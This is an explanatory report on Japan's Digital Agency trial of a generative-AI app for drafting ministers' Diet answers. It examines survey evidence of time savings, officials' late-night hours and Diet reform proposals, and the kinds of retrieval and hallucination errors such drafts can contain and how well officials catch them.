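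## How is the trial run, and what has been measured so far?

Unlike most of Gennai's apps, the drafting app comes from a contractor, NTT Docomo Business, which is part of the telecoms group NTT. Development began in April 2026. In its August presentation, the Digital Agency names three problems the app should ease: the short time available, the need for accurate and consistent answers, and the lack of time to think through the policy and legal issues. Only the first is purely about speed, so the app could be useful even if it didn't let officials go home earlier.

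### What the evaluators thought

By 19 June, 102 officials from 16 ministries and agencies had joined the project as evaluators. The agency chose people with plenty of practical experience, and they commented on the screen layout, the controls and the functions the app needed. 日本時事新聞 reports that the developers have already changed some functions in response.

From 14 to 16 July the agency also held a workshop on the prototype in three-hour sessions for 39 junior officials from 15 ministries. Asking both experienced and junior officials makes sense, because experienced officials can probably recognise a bad answer quickly and junior ones are more likely to need help with an unfamiliar subject.

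About 80% of the evaluators who answered a survey after trying the prototype said they wanted to use the app. This is encouraging, because people who have prepared many Diet answers would probably notice if a tool was useless. But it seems to be the only result the agency has published about the drafting app, and it is weak evidence. 日本時事新聞 gives the percentage but not the number of respondents, so it could represent 80 people or 20.

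Officials may also want to use the app even if it doesn't save them time. Suppose an official normally spends 40 minutes finding old answers and 20 minutes writing. With the app, a draft appears in five minutes, but the official then spends 55 minutes opening the sources, correcting a figure and removing a promise nobody approved. Either way, the answer takes an hour. The official may still prefer the app, and say so in a survey, because correcting a draft can be less tiring than starting from a blank page.

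The evaluators weren't typical users either. They had responded to an open call and helped shape the app, and they judged it before anyone had relied on it during a Diet session.

### The trial in the autumn session

The real test began three and a half weeks into the extraordinary session, the Diet's 222nd, so officials have about six weeks to use the prototype. The agency wants to find out whether the app is effective, how easy it is to use and how good its output is.

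The agency does not seem to have announced how it will measure any of this, or what result would make it delay the full service. It also does not seem to have published any results from the trial by early December. If it waits until the session ends, it will have only about a month, including the New Year holiday, to analyse officials' comments and make changes before the ordinary session opens.

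Officials can still prepare answers with the search app, the chat app or no AI, so comparing preparation times with and without the drafting app could make it look faster or slower than it is. It will look faster if officials use it mainly for routine questions, which are easy to answer anyway, and slower if they use it only when they are stuck.

The app may also eventually perform better than it did in the six weeks. A division that has just started has to spend time filling its document library and learning the app, which it won't have to do again for the next question.

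### Gennai's first three months

Much more evidence is available about Gennai as a whole, but hardly any of it concerns Diet answers. The best usage data come from system logs at the Digital Agency. The agency reported that about 950 of its 1,200 staff used Gennai between May and July 2025, more than 65,000 times in total.

The agency counted each prompt as one use, so an official who tried five versions of a request and then gave up would add five uses without finishing any work.

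Use was also uneven. Users entered about 70 prompts on average, but 184 people entered 100 or more and 178 entered fewer than five. In a typical week, about 350 people used Gennai, less than a third of the staff. Junior officials and specialists from the private sector used it most, while half of the division directors never used it. Officials at that rank take responsibility for Diet answers, and a director who has never used a language model may find it harder to guess where a draft is wrong.

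At the end of the three months, the agency surveyed its staff with an online form. Of the 110 people who answered, 87 said Gennai had helped make their work more efficient. They gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.2 for how much they would need it in future.

These 110 people made up about 9% of the staff, and they used Gennai more than the staff as a whole. In the survey, 80 of them (73%) said they used it at least several times a week, while usage records show that only about 29% of all staff used it even once in a typical week. The survey is useful for finding out what people liked and disliked, but it can't show how much the average employee benefited.

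In the comments, one person reported saving about ten minutes each time they turned notes into a meeting record. Another estimated saving two hours a week when comparing a contractor's meeting record with the transcript. Several complained about weak or outdated models and compared Gennai unfavourably with the AI they used privately. Those complaints may no longer apply, because the best Claude model available in Gennai then was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the agency has long since replaced.

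Two officials also commented on the search app for Diet answers. One liked that it showed the date of each exchange and a link to it. The other pointed out that the minutes of some meetings took more than a month to appear online, so the app could not find the newest answers, and suggested transcribing the video instead. Gennai's newer app for searching shorthand data from the broadcasts may help with this.

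### The government-wide survey of 2026

The agency ran a much larger survey from 21 August to 18 September 2026 and published the results on 30 October, the day it launched the drafting app. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) reports that 6,439 officials answered the 22-question survey, which was again an online form. They are about 3.6% of the 180,000 people with access to Gennai, and it is unclear how well they represent the rest.

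Of the respondents, 3,972 worked in regional offices and 2,467 at ministry headquarters, where officials write most Diet answers. We might therefore learn little about the people who need the drafting app, even from a perfectly representative survey of Gennai's users.

The respondents fall into these groups:

| Use of Gennai | Respondents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Almost every day | 669 | 10.4% |
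| Three or four times a week | 711 | 11.0% |
| Once or twice a week | 1,698 | 26.4% |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | 26.2% |
| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5.0% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21.0% |

The agency's figure of 31.2% for people who rarely or never use Gennai covers only those who had registered. Including the unregistered brings the total to 3,361 people, or 52% of the respondents.

The agency asked only the 3,078 people who used Gennai at least once a week about satisfaction and time. Of these, 16.0% were very satisfied and 55.7% fairly satisfied, which gives the headline figure of 71.7%. That figure excludes anyone who tried Gennai, found it useless and stopped using it.

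The most common reason for not using Gennai, given by 1,166 people, was not knowing how to use it. Another 994 said they regularly used a different AI service. This complicates any comparison between users and non-users, because many non-users also use AI.

### Where the 1.83 hours come from

The agency asked the weekly users how their weekly working time had changed on the tasks for which they had adopted Gennai. They chose from a set of ranges, and the agency replaced each range with a single number, usually its midpoint. The calculation goes like this:

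| Reported change per week | Share of weekly users | Hours counted | Contribution to the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Saved 10 hours or more | 3.2% | 10 | 0.32 |
| Saved 5–10 hours | 5.2% | 7.5 | 0.39 |
| Saved 3–5 hours | 10.9% | 4 | 0.44 |
| Saved 1–3 hours | 35.1% | 2 | 0.70 |
| Changed by less than an hour | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Did not know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spent 1–3 hours more | 0.6% | −2 | −0.01 |
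| Spent 3 hours or more extra | 0.1% | −3 | −0.00 |

The contributions add up to about 1.83 hours (110 minutes) a week. The first four rows add up to 54.4%, the share who felt they had saved at least an hour.

The agency was cautious in some of its choices, counting people who didn't know as saving nothing and everyone in the top group as saving exactly ten hours. But the 8.4% who reported saving at least five hours account for nearly two fifths of the average, so if some of them guessed too high, the true average would be noticeably lower.

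The 1.83-hour figure also covers only weekly users. If everyone else who answered the survey saved no time, the average for all respondents would be about 53 minutes a week. That is probably a little too low, because people who use Gennai once or twice a month may also save some time.

A bigger problem is that nobody timed the work. To answer the question, an official had to remember how long each task took before Gennai, estimate how long it takes now and add up the differences over a week. Most people don't track their work this closely, and the tasks may have changed since.

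The survey responses about quality are more directly relevant to drafting. 日本時事新聞 reports that the benefit weekly users chose most often, with 1,498 people, was that AI sped up the first draft and made it less of a burden to start from nothing. The drafting app should offer the same benefit. But 949 people had encountered inaccurate or unreliable answers, and 627 had found the output a lot of work to correct or adapt. An official can tolerate a few mistakes in notes for a colleague, but a Diet answer needs a full check, so corrections could take a much larger share of the total time.

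Some officials were pleased to report that their working time had gone up because AI let them do the work to a higher standard. The same could happen with Diet answers. If officials use the time they save to prepare better for follow-up questions, the app will have done what the agency hoped without reducing their working hours. Others worried that their managers would give them the work of colleagues who can't or won't use AI, which might leave the keenest users with longer days.

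The agency plans a second survey around January 2027 to see what has changed since it introduced the agent tools. The full drafting app should arrive at about the same time, so a survey that early in the ordinary session would probably capture first impressions of the app at best.

### Reported and observed savings

The British government has run similar surveys on a larger scale. In the last three months of 2024, it gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users thought they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Gennai's 110 minutes a week come to 22 minutes per working day, which is close to the British figure. Both figures are users' own estimates, so their similarity doesn't show that officials in either country really saved that much time.

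Britain's Department for Business and Trade went further. It gave 1,000 staff Copilot in the same months and asked users to record in diaries how much time they saved. It also watched people with and without Copilot do set tasks, and assessed the results.

The Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than the others. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well, although users had recorded time savings for data analysis in their diaries. The department found no robust evidence that Copilot had made its staff more productive, even though 72% of users were satisfied, almost the same share as in the Gennai survey.

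Few people did the observed tasks, and AI models have improved a lot since 2024, so the Excel result in particular is probably out of date. But people can still misjudge how much time even a good tool saves them. The results also differed a lot between tasks. Finding past answers is perhaps closest to summarising reports, which Copilot did well, but none of the tasks was much like agreeing on the exact wording of a minister's commitment.

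Japan also has a few results for individual tasks. In 2025 the agriculture ministry asked rice farmers about their future production and received 8,095 responses. The Digital Agency used AI to test more than 20 of the ministry's hypotheses about them. The agency says such an analysis takes three days with AI and estimates that one official would have needed two months. Nobody did the same analysis by hand for comparison, but the difference is so large that AI probably saved time even if the estimate is well off.

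The National Police Agency has a result that is closer to a measurement. Its staff were checking tens of thousands of posts a week on X for ones that recruit people to commit crimes. The Digital Agency built a prototype that filters the posts, which cut the number staff had to read to about a third. That clearly reduces their work, but it doesn't show how many recruitment posts the filter missed. A faster search for past Diet answers raises the same issue, because an official can save time by reading fewer documents but miss the one that mattered.

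### What would show that the drafting app works

The most useful measurement would be the time from the moment a division receives a question to the moment a senior official approves the answer, including every check and correction. Timing only the first draft would almost guarantee a good result, since the app can write one in minutes. The ministry should also count the hours of everyone involved. If a junior official finishes half an hour earlier but the bureau chief needs half an hour longer to find the mistakes, nobody has gained anything. (The official survey of Diet working hours records when all the answers for a committee meeting are finished, which is too coarse to pick out the effect of one app.)

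To make the comparison fair, the control tower that assigns the questions could choose at random which ones officials prepare with the drafting app and which with their usual tools. Each group would then have a similar mix of easy and hard questions. The usual tools should include the search app, because the drafting app has to be better than what officials already have.

This would take a realistic number of questions. Suppose an answer takes two hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, and the ministry wants to detect a saving of 15 minutes. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), it would need about 250 questions in each group. At the 2016 average of 49 answers on the day before a committee meeting, one ministry could collect 500 questions in about ten such days. In practice it would need more questions,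 because those that go to the same division resemble each other and some officials would forget to record their time.

Quality needs to be measured separately from time saved, because a ministry could save time simply by checking less. The 102 evaluators would be well placed to score finished answers for accuracy, consistency with policy and how directly they respond to the lawmaker, without knowing which ones began as the app's drafts. They could also compare the app's first draft with the approved text and record what kind of changes officials made. Correcting a figure and removing a promise are both small edits, but missing the promise would be much more serious.

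The agency could test the contradiction check with drafts that contain deliberate mistakes, such as an outdated figure or a commitment that goes beyond earlier answers. It would need to record how many the check finds and how often it flags harmless differences, because an official who has dismissed 20 false alarms in one evening might well dismiss the next warning even if it is correct.

Suggesting follow-up questions would be the easiest function to evaluate, because the app makes its predictions before the meeting and the minutes later show what the lawmaker asked. The agency could count how many of the real follow-up questions the app had suggested and how many the officials had predicted on their own. It would also have to count the suggestions that never came up, because an app that proposed 50 follow-up questions for every answer would predict nearly all the real ones but leave officials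 with far more to prepare.

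## Could the app shorten officials' nights?

During the 2026 budget season, officials finished the last answers for a committee meeting at 1:27 in the morning on average. The personnel bureau surveyed 26 ministries and agencies from 27 February to 7 April, while the budget committees of both houses were sitting. 日本時事新聞 reports that officials could start on the last answer at 18:28 and took another 6 hours 59 minutes to finish everything.

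The average time for all lawmakers' notices was 11:40. The 18:28 average covers only the last answer of the day, which a single late notice or slow briefing can delay. Of the 1,585 notices, 101 (6.4%) arrived after 18:00 on the day before the meeting.

These are the averages from the bureau's surveys since autumn 2022:

| Survey period | Average notice | Last answer could start | All answers finished | Span |
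|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 Nov–10 Dec 2022 | 12:18 | 19:54 | 2:56 | 7 h 2 min |
| 15 May–21 June 2023 | 11:04 | 18:26 | 1:42 | 7 h 16 min |
| 13 Nov–13 Dec 2023 | 11:14 | 18:26 | 1:31 | 7 h 5 min |
| 5 Feb–31 Mar 2024 | 12:01 | 18:18 | 0:48 | 6 h 30 min |
| 4 Feb–31 Mar 2025 | 11:30 | 18:32 | 1:48 | 7 h 16 min |
| 27 Feb–7 Apr 2026 | 11:40 | 18:28 | 1:27 | 6 h 59 min |

The span ends when a ministry has finished all its answers for the day, including agreement with other ministries and approval by senior officials, so it doesn't measure how long one answer takes to write. Many officials will have gone home before then, and some of those who stayed were probably waiting for somebody else's decision.

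The figures also leave out printing the answers and briefing the minister, which come later, so officials can still be working after 1:27 a.m. The bureau also excludes weekends and holidays that fall between the meeting and the previous working day. When it included them in its autumn 2022 survey, the average span rose to 9 hours 58 minutes.

Only the last three surveys took place in budget season, and the span varied by 46 minutes among them even without the drafting app. A half-hour improvement in the 2027 survey could therefore easily be due to chance.

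### Overtime above 100 hours

Staff in departments whose workload depends heavily on others, such as the Diet, are normally supposed to work less than 100 hours of overtime a month. The National Personnel Authority (人事院), which oversees civil servants' working conditions, reported in January 2026 that 5,121 of them, or 6.7%, had exceeded the limit in fiscal 2024. Of these, 4,792 worked at ministry headquarters, where the share was 11.9%.

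Overtime also averaged more than 80 hours a month over two to six months for 7,118 officials. Jiji Press notes that both levels are key risk thresholds for death from overwork. It names Diet answers as a major reason for the long hours, along with budgets and legislation, so the app could affect only part of the overtime.

The number above 100 hours had already fallen from 5,821 the year before. AI on Gennai can't have caused that drop, because the platform opened after fiscal 2024 had ended. In its personnel policy for fiscal 2026, the government now tells ministries to use generative AI to reduce overtime and keep cases above 100 hours to a minimum. The National Personnel Authority is also extending its hands-on support to more ministries, according to its August 2026 report.

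Long hours are one reason officials want to leave, but not the most common one. The Cabinet Secretariat surveyed staff in fiscal 2024 and found 5,105 non-managers who wanted to leave within about three years or were already preparing to. Of these, 45.8% felt they weren't building skills, while 38.2% said they couldn't balance work with the rest of their lives. An app that took over some of the copying and searching might therefore help a little with retention, even if it didn't shorten their hours.

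### How much earlier could the work end?

The app can shorten the search for material, the first draft and the check against past answers. It can't let officials start earlier, and people still have to agree on the text with other ministries and approve it. The nearly seven hours that 日本時事新聞 gives for the tasks the app can shorten also include agreement and approval, so that figure is too high.

Nobody seems to have measured how the time divides between these tasks. The economy ministry's internal deadlines, which the personnel bureau described in the 2022 survey, give a rough idea. They run from the moment the table of questions goes out:

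- within 1.5 hours, the minister's secretariat clears the answer
- within 3 hours, the minister's own secretaries clear it
- within 4 hours, officials submit it

This schedule gives officials 90 of the 240 minutes, or 37.5%, to search, draft, check and get the first approvals. The ministry may often miss these targets, but they suggest that the tasks the app can help with take up less than half the evening.

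Suppose search, drafting and checking fill 40% of the 419 minutes, and the app halves that time. Both numbers are assumptions. The three tasks would take 84 minutes instead of 168, so work would end 84 minutes earlier, at about 12:03 a.m.

Other assumptions give these finishing times:

| Share of the span the app can affect | App cuts it by 25% | By 50% | By 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 1:01 | 0:35 | 0:08 |
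| 40% | 0:45 | 0:03 | 23:21 |
| 60% | 0:24 | 23:21 | 22:18 |

To finish at 22:00, officials would have to cut 207 minutes, about half the span. Even if the app did its 40% instantly, they would finish at 22:39.

Saving 84 minutes a night would still be worthwhile. An official who stayed to the end on ten nights a month would save 14 hours, enough to bring someone with 110 hours of overtime below the limit. But the 84-minute figure may be optimistic, since Gennai's weekly users thought they saved 110 minutes a week across all their tasks.

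The estimate also assumes that every minute saved brings the end of the night forward, which often won't be true. A division might have ten answers to prepare, nine of them routine and one that needs the finance ministry's agreement, which arrives at 1:15. If the app speeds up the nine, several people can go home earlier, but the division still finishes at the same time. The survey would show no improvement, even though the app had helped most of the staff.

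The minister's secretaries may also become the new bottleneck. If all the divisions send them drafts an hour earlier, the secretaries can start sooner, which helps, but they still have the same number to read.

### Extra checking and extra drafts

Comparing the app's draft with its sources is partly new work. Someone who writes an answer from a document has usually just read it, but someone who receives a finished draft has to find the passage behind each claim. In the example above, an extra half hour of checking would reduce the saving from 84 minutes to 54, and work would end at 0:33.

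Faster drafting may also lead to more drafts. A bureau chief who knows the app can write several versions may ask for three, and officials may feel they should prepare an answer to each follow-up question it suggests.

A meeting's timetable would not prevent this. In the 2022 survey, the length of a lawmaker's slot explained only about 5% of the variation in how many answers a ministry prepared, probably in part because the lawmaker may spend most of the slot on another ministry. The count includes answers to questions that officials merely expect, and they can always think of more such questions.

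If officials used the app to prepare 50% more answers, half of the 84-minute saving would disappear, and they would finish at 0:45. If they prepared twice as many, they would save nothing. The extra answers might leave the minister better prepared, but a ministry that wants shorter nights would probably have to limit the number of drafts.

### Faster approval

Ministries have other ways to shorten the part of the evening that the app doesn't affect. When the personnel bureau asked five organisations about their methods as part of the 2022 survey, the Digital Agency was handling almost the whole process in Microsoft Teams, a chat and file-sharing program. Drafters and the minister's secretaries edited the same file, and senior officials approved it in a group chat. One official recalled that with email, they could lose track of each answer's progress after ten minutes away from their desk.

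During busy debates on bills, the education ministry had separate teams attend the question briefings, write answers, make corrections, obtain approvals and consult other ministries. The personnel bureau held practice sessions for staff who had never prepared a Diet answer.

A Word file from the drafting app should fit into most of these arrangements. But good office software hasn't obviously shortened officials' nights, since the average span was 7 hours 2 minutes in that survey and 6 hours 59 minutes in 2026. This is only weak evidence that the best examples don't help, because the surveys don't show how many ministries copied them.

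### Earlier notice

When officials finish depends heavily on when they can start. In the spring 2023 survey, they could start the last answer 88 minutes earlier than in the autumn 2022 survey, and they finished 74 minutes earlier. That is nearly as much time as the app saves in the worked example, and officials didn't have to work any faster. The surveys covered different parts of the parliamentary year, though, so the earlier start may not be the only cause.

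The average time of notice is less informative. In the 2024 survey it was half an hour later than in 2025, and more notices came after 18:00 (173 of 2,500, against 96 of 2,358), but officials finished an hour earlier. Perhaps the 2024 questions were easier or needed less agreement.

Lawmakers aren't always to blame for late notices. Of the 96 late notices in the 2025 survey, 55 were for meetings that committees had scheduled only the day before, so the lawmakers couldn't reasonably have given notice much earlier. The other 41 look easier to avoid because those meetings had been scheduled further ahead.

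A group of officials campaigning for better working conditions made the same point in *国会業務等の更なる効率化に向けた提言* (2023). The first of their six requests was for committees to set their dates earlier. They also wanted to stop requiring every minister to attend some budget and audit committee meetings regardless of the questions. Many ministers sat there all day without answering a question, so their staff had to brief them in the evening.

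### Briefings and paper

The group also described avoidable waste around the question briefing. Officials from several divisions often had to go to a lawmaker's office at the same time, and some waited in the corridor for almost an hour. Some lawmakers didn't allow any questions about their notice, so the answer could miss the point.

Online briefings would save officials the walk and the wait, but they have become less common. Officials used them for 7% of notices in autumn 2022, 8.8% in early 2024 and only 5.2% in early 2025. Of the 96 notices after 18:00 in 2025, when time is shortest, officials handled one with an online briefing and 80 in other ways, such as by telephone, which may be even quicker.

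In 2023 more than half of all notices still came by fax, according to the group. A lawmaker's staff would type the questions, print them and fax them, and officials would then type them again. An AI model can probably read a fax well enough now, but emailing the questions would avoid the printing and retyping and give the drafting app clean text.

Paper also causes extra work at the other end of the process. Digital Agency staff told the personnel bureau that answering from a tablet had spared them much of the late-night work of printing documents and attaching index tabs.

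Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi recently ended a different paper routine at his ministry. Junior officials used to print material that the ministry was publishing anyway, put it in envelopes and carry it to lawmakers' offices, a round trip of at least half an hour. Koizumi explained the decision to an upper house committee on 9 June 2026, and J-CAST News reports that staff no longer have to stay late to print the material. The change doesn't make Diet answers quicker to write, but it spares similar officials a chore without using AI.

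### Proposals for the Diet

On 7 July 2026 a study group of lawmakers from seven parties published *立法府機能強化に向けた提言*, a set of proposals for using AI and digital technology in the Diet. Takahiro Anno, who heads the small party Team Mirai, and Masaaki Taira of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party lead the group.

One proposal is to consider an electronic system for question notices. The system would hold all notices in one place, so offices would not have to pass them along, and it would record their contents and arrival times. The committee's secretariat would still help prevent mistakes and prepare meetings. This could save some time between notice and drafting, and the records would show who was late. But the proposal contains no deadline, so a lawmaker could still send a notice at 20:00.

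The group also wants lawmakers and ministers to be able to go online during committee meetings. If officials could send a figure to the minister's tablet while a lawmaker was still speaking, they might need to prepare for fewer follow-up questions the night before. Other proposals would reduce faxes and printed handouts and let officials enter lawmakers' office buildings with less paperwork.

The group would also like Diet staff and lawmakers to have Gennai, which the lower house's secretariat already has, or a similar system of their own. An AI assistant could help lawmakers write clear questions early, or simply write more questions. If they wrote more, answering the extra questions would use up some of the time the drafting app saves officials.

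A lower house subcommittee on Diet reform took up the proposals in October. It had met five times by 11 November, but question notice is not among its three agenda items, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *国会改革の小委、首相の国会出席は議題に並ばず* (2026). They are:

- electronic petitions, and AI for the house's own staff
- tablets in meetings, and monitors to show the remaining question time
- publication of the handouts that lawmakers use in committee

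It is hard to tell how the talks are going because the members spoke informally, with no official record, for 114 of the five meetings' 128 minutes.

A more drastic change would be to have the prime minister and other ministers attend fewer meetings. Fumitake Fujita of the Japan Innovation Party told the budget committee in October that the prime minister had attended the Diet on 72 days in 2022, compared with 50 in Britain and 13 in Germany. Fujita wants the prime minister to answer only on major national issues and leave the rest to the responsible ministers. Officials would still have to write most of those answers for those ministers. The opposition firmly rejects any cut in attendance, and the subject isn't on the subcommittee's agenda.

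Eiichiro Washio, a senior ruling-party member of the committee that oversees the subcommittee, said in October that the changes the parties agree on would begin with the next ordinary session. The full drafting app is due in the same session. If tablets reduce printing while the app speeds up drafting, officials may well get home earlier, but it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the app.

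## What mistakes can the drafts contain, and will officials catch them?

A mistake in a draft answer matters more than one in an internal memo, because the minister may read it out and it would then stay in the minutes. The Digital Agency doesn't seem to have published an error rate for the app, so the best evidence comes from similar tools that search laws, court judgments and parliamentary records.

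### Invented facts

In the made-up bus stop example, a draft might contain a claim that the minister, in committee on 12 June, promised a review of the paperwork, although the committee didn't meet that day. The date and the wording would look normal.

Retrieval helps most with this kind of mistake, because a model given the minister's real answer from March is less likely to make one up.

But a model can also treat missing information as evidence that something didn't happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much money a company raised in December 2018. The system answered that the company had raised none. The documents it had retrieved covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, so it should have responded that it couldn't answer. Similarly, a draft could include the claim that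 no town has complained about the paperwork because nobody put a complaint in the document library. An official would find this hard to check because there would be no source passage to compare it with.

### Misread sources

If the minister said in March that the ministry would "consider improvements" and the draft says it "has decided on improvements", the draft reports a decision the government hasn't made, even though the source is real and the date is correct. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval systems on Canadian court judgments and found equally small errors, including confusion between "shall not" and "may not".

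A model can also mix up who said what. The minutes record a lawmaker's accusation next to the minister's reply, and a summary could present the accusation as the government's view.

The internal affairs ministry (総務省) reports in *国の行政機関におけるAI利活用の信頼性確保に向けて* (2026) that it had a similar problem with an app that answers officials' questions about information disclosure. The developers loaded about 20,000 past opinions from the board that reviews refusals to disclose documents. When given the full text, the app also drew on the two sides' arguments, so they kept only the board's conclusions and reasons. Diet minutes would need similar filtering.

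### Missed and outdated answers

A search for shade at bus stops might miss, say, an environment minister's past answer about "heat measures at boarding points". The Digital Agency says the search app lowers this risk by adding keywords the official didn't think of. That is plausible, but searches still miss a lot. In the best setup that Zhao and colleagues tested, the first ten results included 46% of the judgments listed as relevant, and the first 25 included 63%.

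Those figures make the search look worse than it was, because the lists were incomplete and a lawyer can often answer well from a few of the relevant judgments. A minister has less room for error, because even if the search finds nine of ten relevant past answers, the lawmaker may have the tenth.

A search can also find an answer that no longer applies, such as one given before babies were exempted from the My Number Card photo requirement. The draft would then repeat the old rule with a genuine citation. Retrieval doesn't prevent this error unless the system also accounts for dates and later changes.

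Unfortunately, researchers have hardly measured this kind of error, although it may be the most important one for Diet answers. Zhao and colleagues largely ignored whether a judgment was still current. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, had only three questions out of 317 that depended on time or place, too few to analyse. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for writing from retrieved documents.)

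### Misjudged questions

A draft can answer the wrong question even if every sentence in it is true. In the bus stop example, the lawmaker wants the ministry to drop the surveyor's drawing. A draft that explained the subsidy's purpose and gave the number of applications would pass a fact check but wouldn't address that request. Better retrieval wouldn't help, because the app would be searching for the wrong information.

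Questions with a false premise are especially risky. If a lawmaker asks why the ministry cut a subsidy last year when it didn't, a draft that explains the cut would have the ministry concede something that never happened.

Das and colleagues included false-premise questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One was how the law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. A legal expert wrote 26 more false-premise questions about the GDPR for a second test. Depending on the system, 12% to 54% of the answers contained an unsupported claim. All six systems in that test did worse on these questions than on either of the other two types.

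### How often similar tools go wrong

Das and colleagues combined four language models with two ways of searching, one by keyword and one by meaning. They asked the eight resulting systems 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. They then split each answer into individual claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. These are the shares of answers with at least one unsupported claim:

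| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, meaning | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

Searching by meaning made GPT-4 more reliable and GPT-5 less so, which means that developers can't choose the search method and the model separately.

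Most of the faulty answers contained just one unsupported claim. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and only 1.5% of them lacked support. That is a good result, but one unsupported claim among 18 is easy to overlook.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Das and colleagues also counted answers that contradicted the evidence, but those figures are hard to interpret. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, 16.6% of answers contradicted the evidence, twice the share with any unsupported claim. That should be impossible if every answer that contradicts the evidence also counts as having an unsupported claim. Perhaps the two counts came from different checking methods.

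The results also depend heavily on who writes the questions. On the legal expert's questions about the civil code, the same GPT-5 system had an unsupported claim in 33.8% of its answers, up from 8.3%, so a ministry would learn more from testing the app on its own past questions than from any published benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues asked AI systems 532 questions, which a model had written to resemble real legal research and experts had checked. Between 23% and 29% of the claims in the answers lacked support in the documents the systems had retrieved. When the researchers instead gave the models passages from the right judgments, as if the search had been perfect, that share fell by only two to five percentage points, to between 20% and 25%. The answers did, however, agree much more closely with those of the experts.

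The researchers also read 25 unsupported claims from each of two setups. Hallucinations made up 58% of them in one setup and 40% in the other. The rest were mostly reasonable summaries or background. They estimate that 8% to 29% of all claims were hallucinations. The top figure assumes that every unsupported claim from the worst system was a hallucination.

The drafting app may well do better, because these models are older or much smaller than the best ones on Gennai. A Diet answer is also only a few short paragraphs, while the Canadian answers averaged 6,000 to 15,000 characters. Even so, if a Diet answer makes six factual claims and 1.5% of them are unsupported, a ministry that prepares 49 answers in a day would have four or five unsupported claims to find among 294.

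The closest test on parliamentary records comes from Italy. Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026), in *Who Speaks Matters*, built a system that summarises what each party in the lower house has said on a topic, with quotations. On 15 policy topics, their system scored a perfect 1.00 for the faithfulness of its quotations, compared with 0.95 for Google's NotebookLM.

Their system stores the exact position of each passage in the official transcript and copies the words from there, so the language model cannot change them. The summary around the quotation can still be wrong, but an official would not need to check the quotation's wording.

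Developers can also improve accuracy by changing how an app weighs its source documents. The internal affairs ministry required its disclosure app to answer only from the supplied sources and to cite them. But when someone asked in November 2025 how to disclose a document larger than A3, the app gave a vague answer with many citations. It had given a short overview the same weight as the detailed manual. After the developers instructed it to prefer the manual, the ministry's own experts raised their accuracy score from 3 to 5. This is only one question, but it took someone who knew the law to notice that the answer was inadequate despite its citations.

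### What a contradiction check can detect

The drafting app's contradiction check should be good at finding clear differences from the library, like the new figure and the unapproved promise in the bus stop draft. It can't compare the draft with a past answer that is missing from the library, and it is unlikely to detect that the draft misses the point of the question.

Outdated answers can cause the check to pass a wrong draft and flag a correct one. Suppose the library contains five answers from before the exemption for babies and none from after it. A draft that wrongly says babies need a photo would pass because it agrees with all five, while a correct draft would contradict them and give the official a warning.

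False alarms are likely too. Zhao and colleagues read two samples of claims that an automatic check had flagged, and found that 42% of the claims in one and 60% in the other were acceptable. The drafting app compares texts differently and may do better or worse.

### When errors enter the library

When officials return finished answers to the document library, a mistake in one can spread to later drafts. If an official misses the false claim that no town has complained and returns the answer, the next draft can repeat the claim and cite that answer as its source. Once the second answer is in the library too, the claim has two sources, and the contradiction check will find that they agree, even though the second took the claim from the first.

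Small changes in wording can also accumulate. "Will consider improvements" might become "is working on improvements" in the next answer and "is improving the procedure" in the one after that. Each change looks harmless if the official compares the draft only with the latest answer.

Officials have always copied old answers, so the risk of repeating old errors existed before AI. The app could increase that risk by speeding up the copying and giving officials less reason to read the original documents. Nobody seems to know how large the effect would be in a ministry. If, for example, 2% of the answers in a library contained an error and the app used five answers for each draft, about one draft in ten would draw on at least one faulty answer, though it wouldn't always repeat the error.

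A ministry could reduce the risk by recording where each answer came from and whether the minister gave it. The app could then rank the minutes and original documents above prepared answers that nobody used, much as the disclosure app ranks the manual above the overview. When officials discover a mistake, they would also need to find and correct the later answers that repeated it.

### How well people check

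According to 日本時事新聞, the agency wants officials comparing a draft with its sources to check that the facts are accurate, the wording is appropriate, and the draft is consistent with past answers and government policy.

An official who follows this rule should catch most invented facts and misread sources. But to catch a missed or outdated answer, the official has to search beyond the documents the app found, which takes time. Officials often do this work late in the evening, close to a deadline.

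People tend to check less well when they are in a hurry. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) had people judge true news and false, AI-generated news on their phones. Time limits made them worse at recognising the false news.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested a task closer to preparing a parliamentary answer. They gave 393 people documents of varying reliability and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic issue. Some people had 10 minutes and others had 30. Some could use a language model from the start, some only near the end, and some not at all.

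With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who started on their own. Having 30 minutes instead hardly helped them, and they then wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents than the other group.

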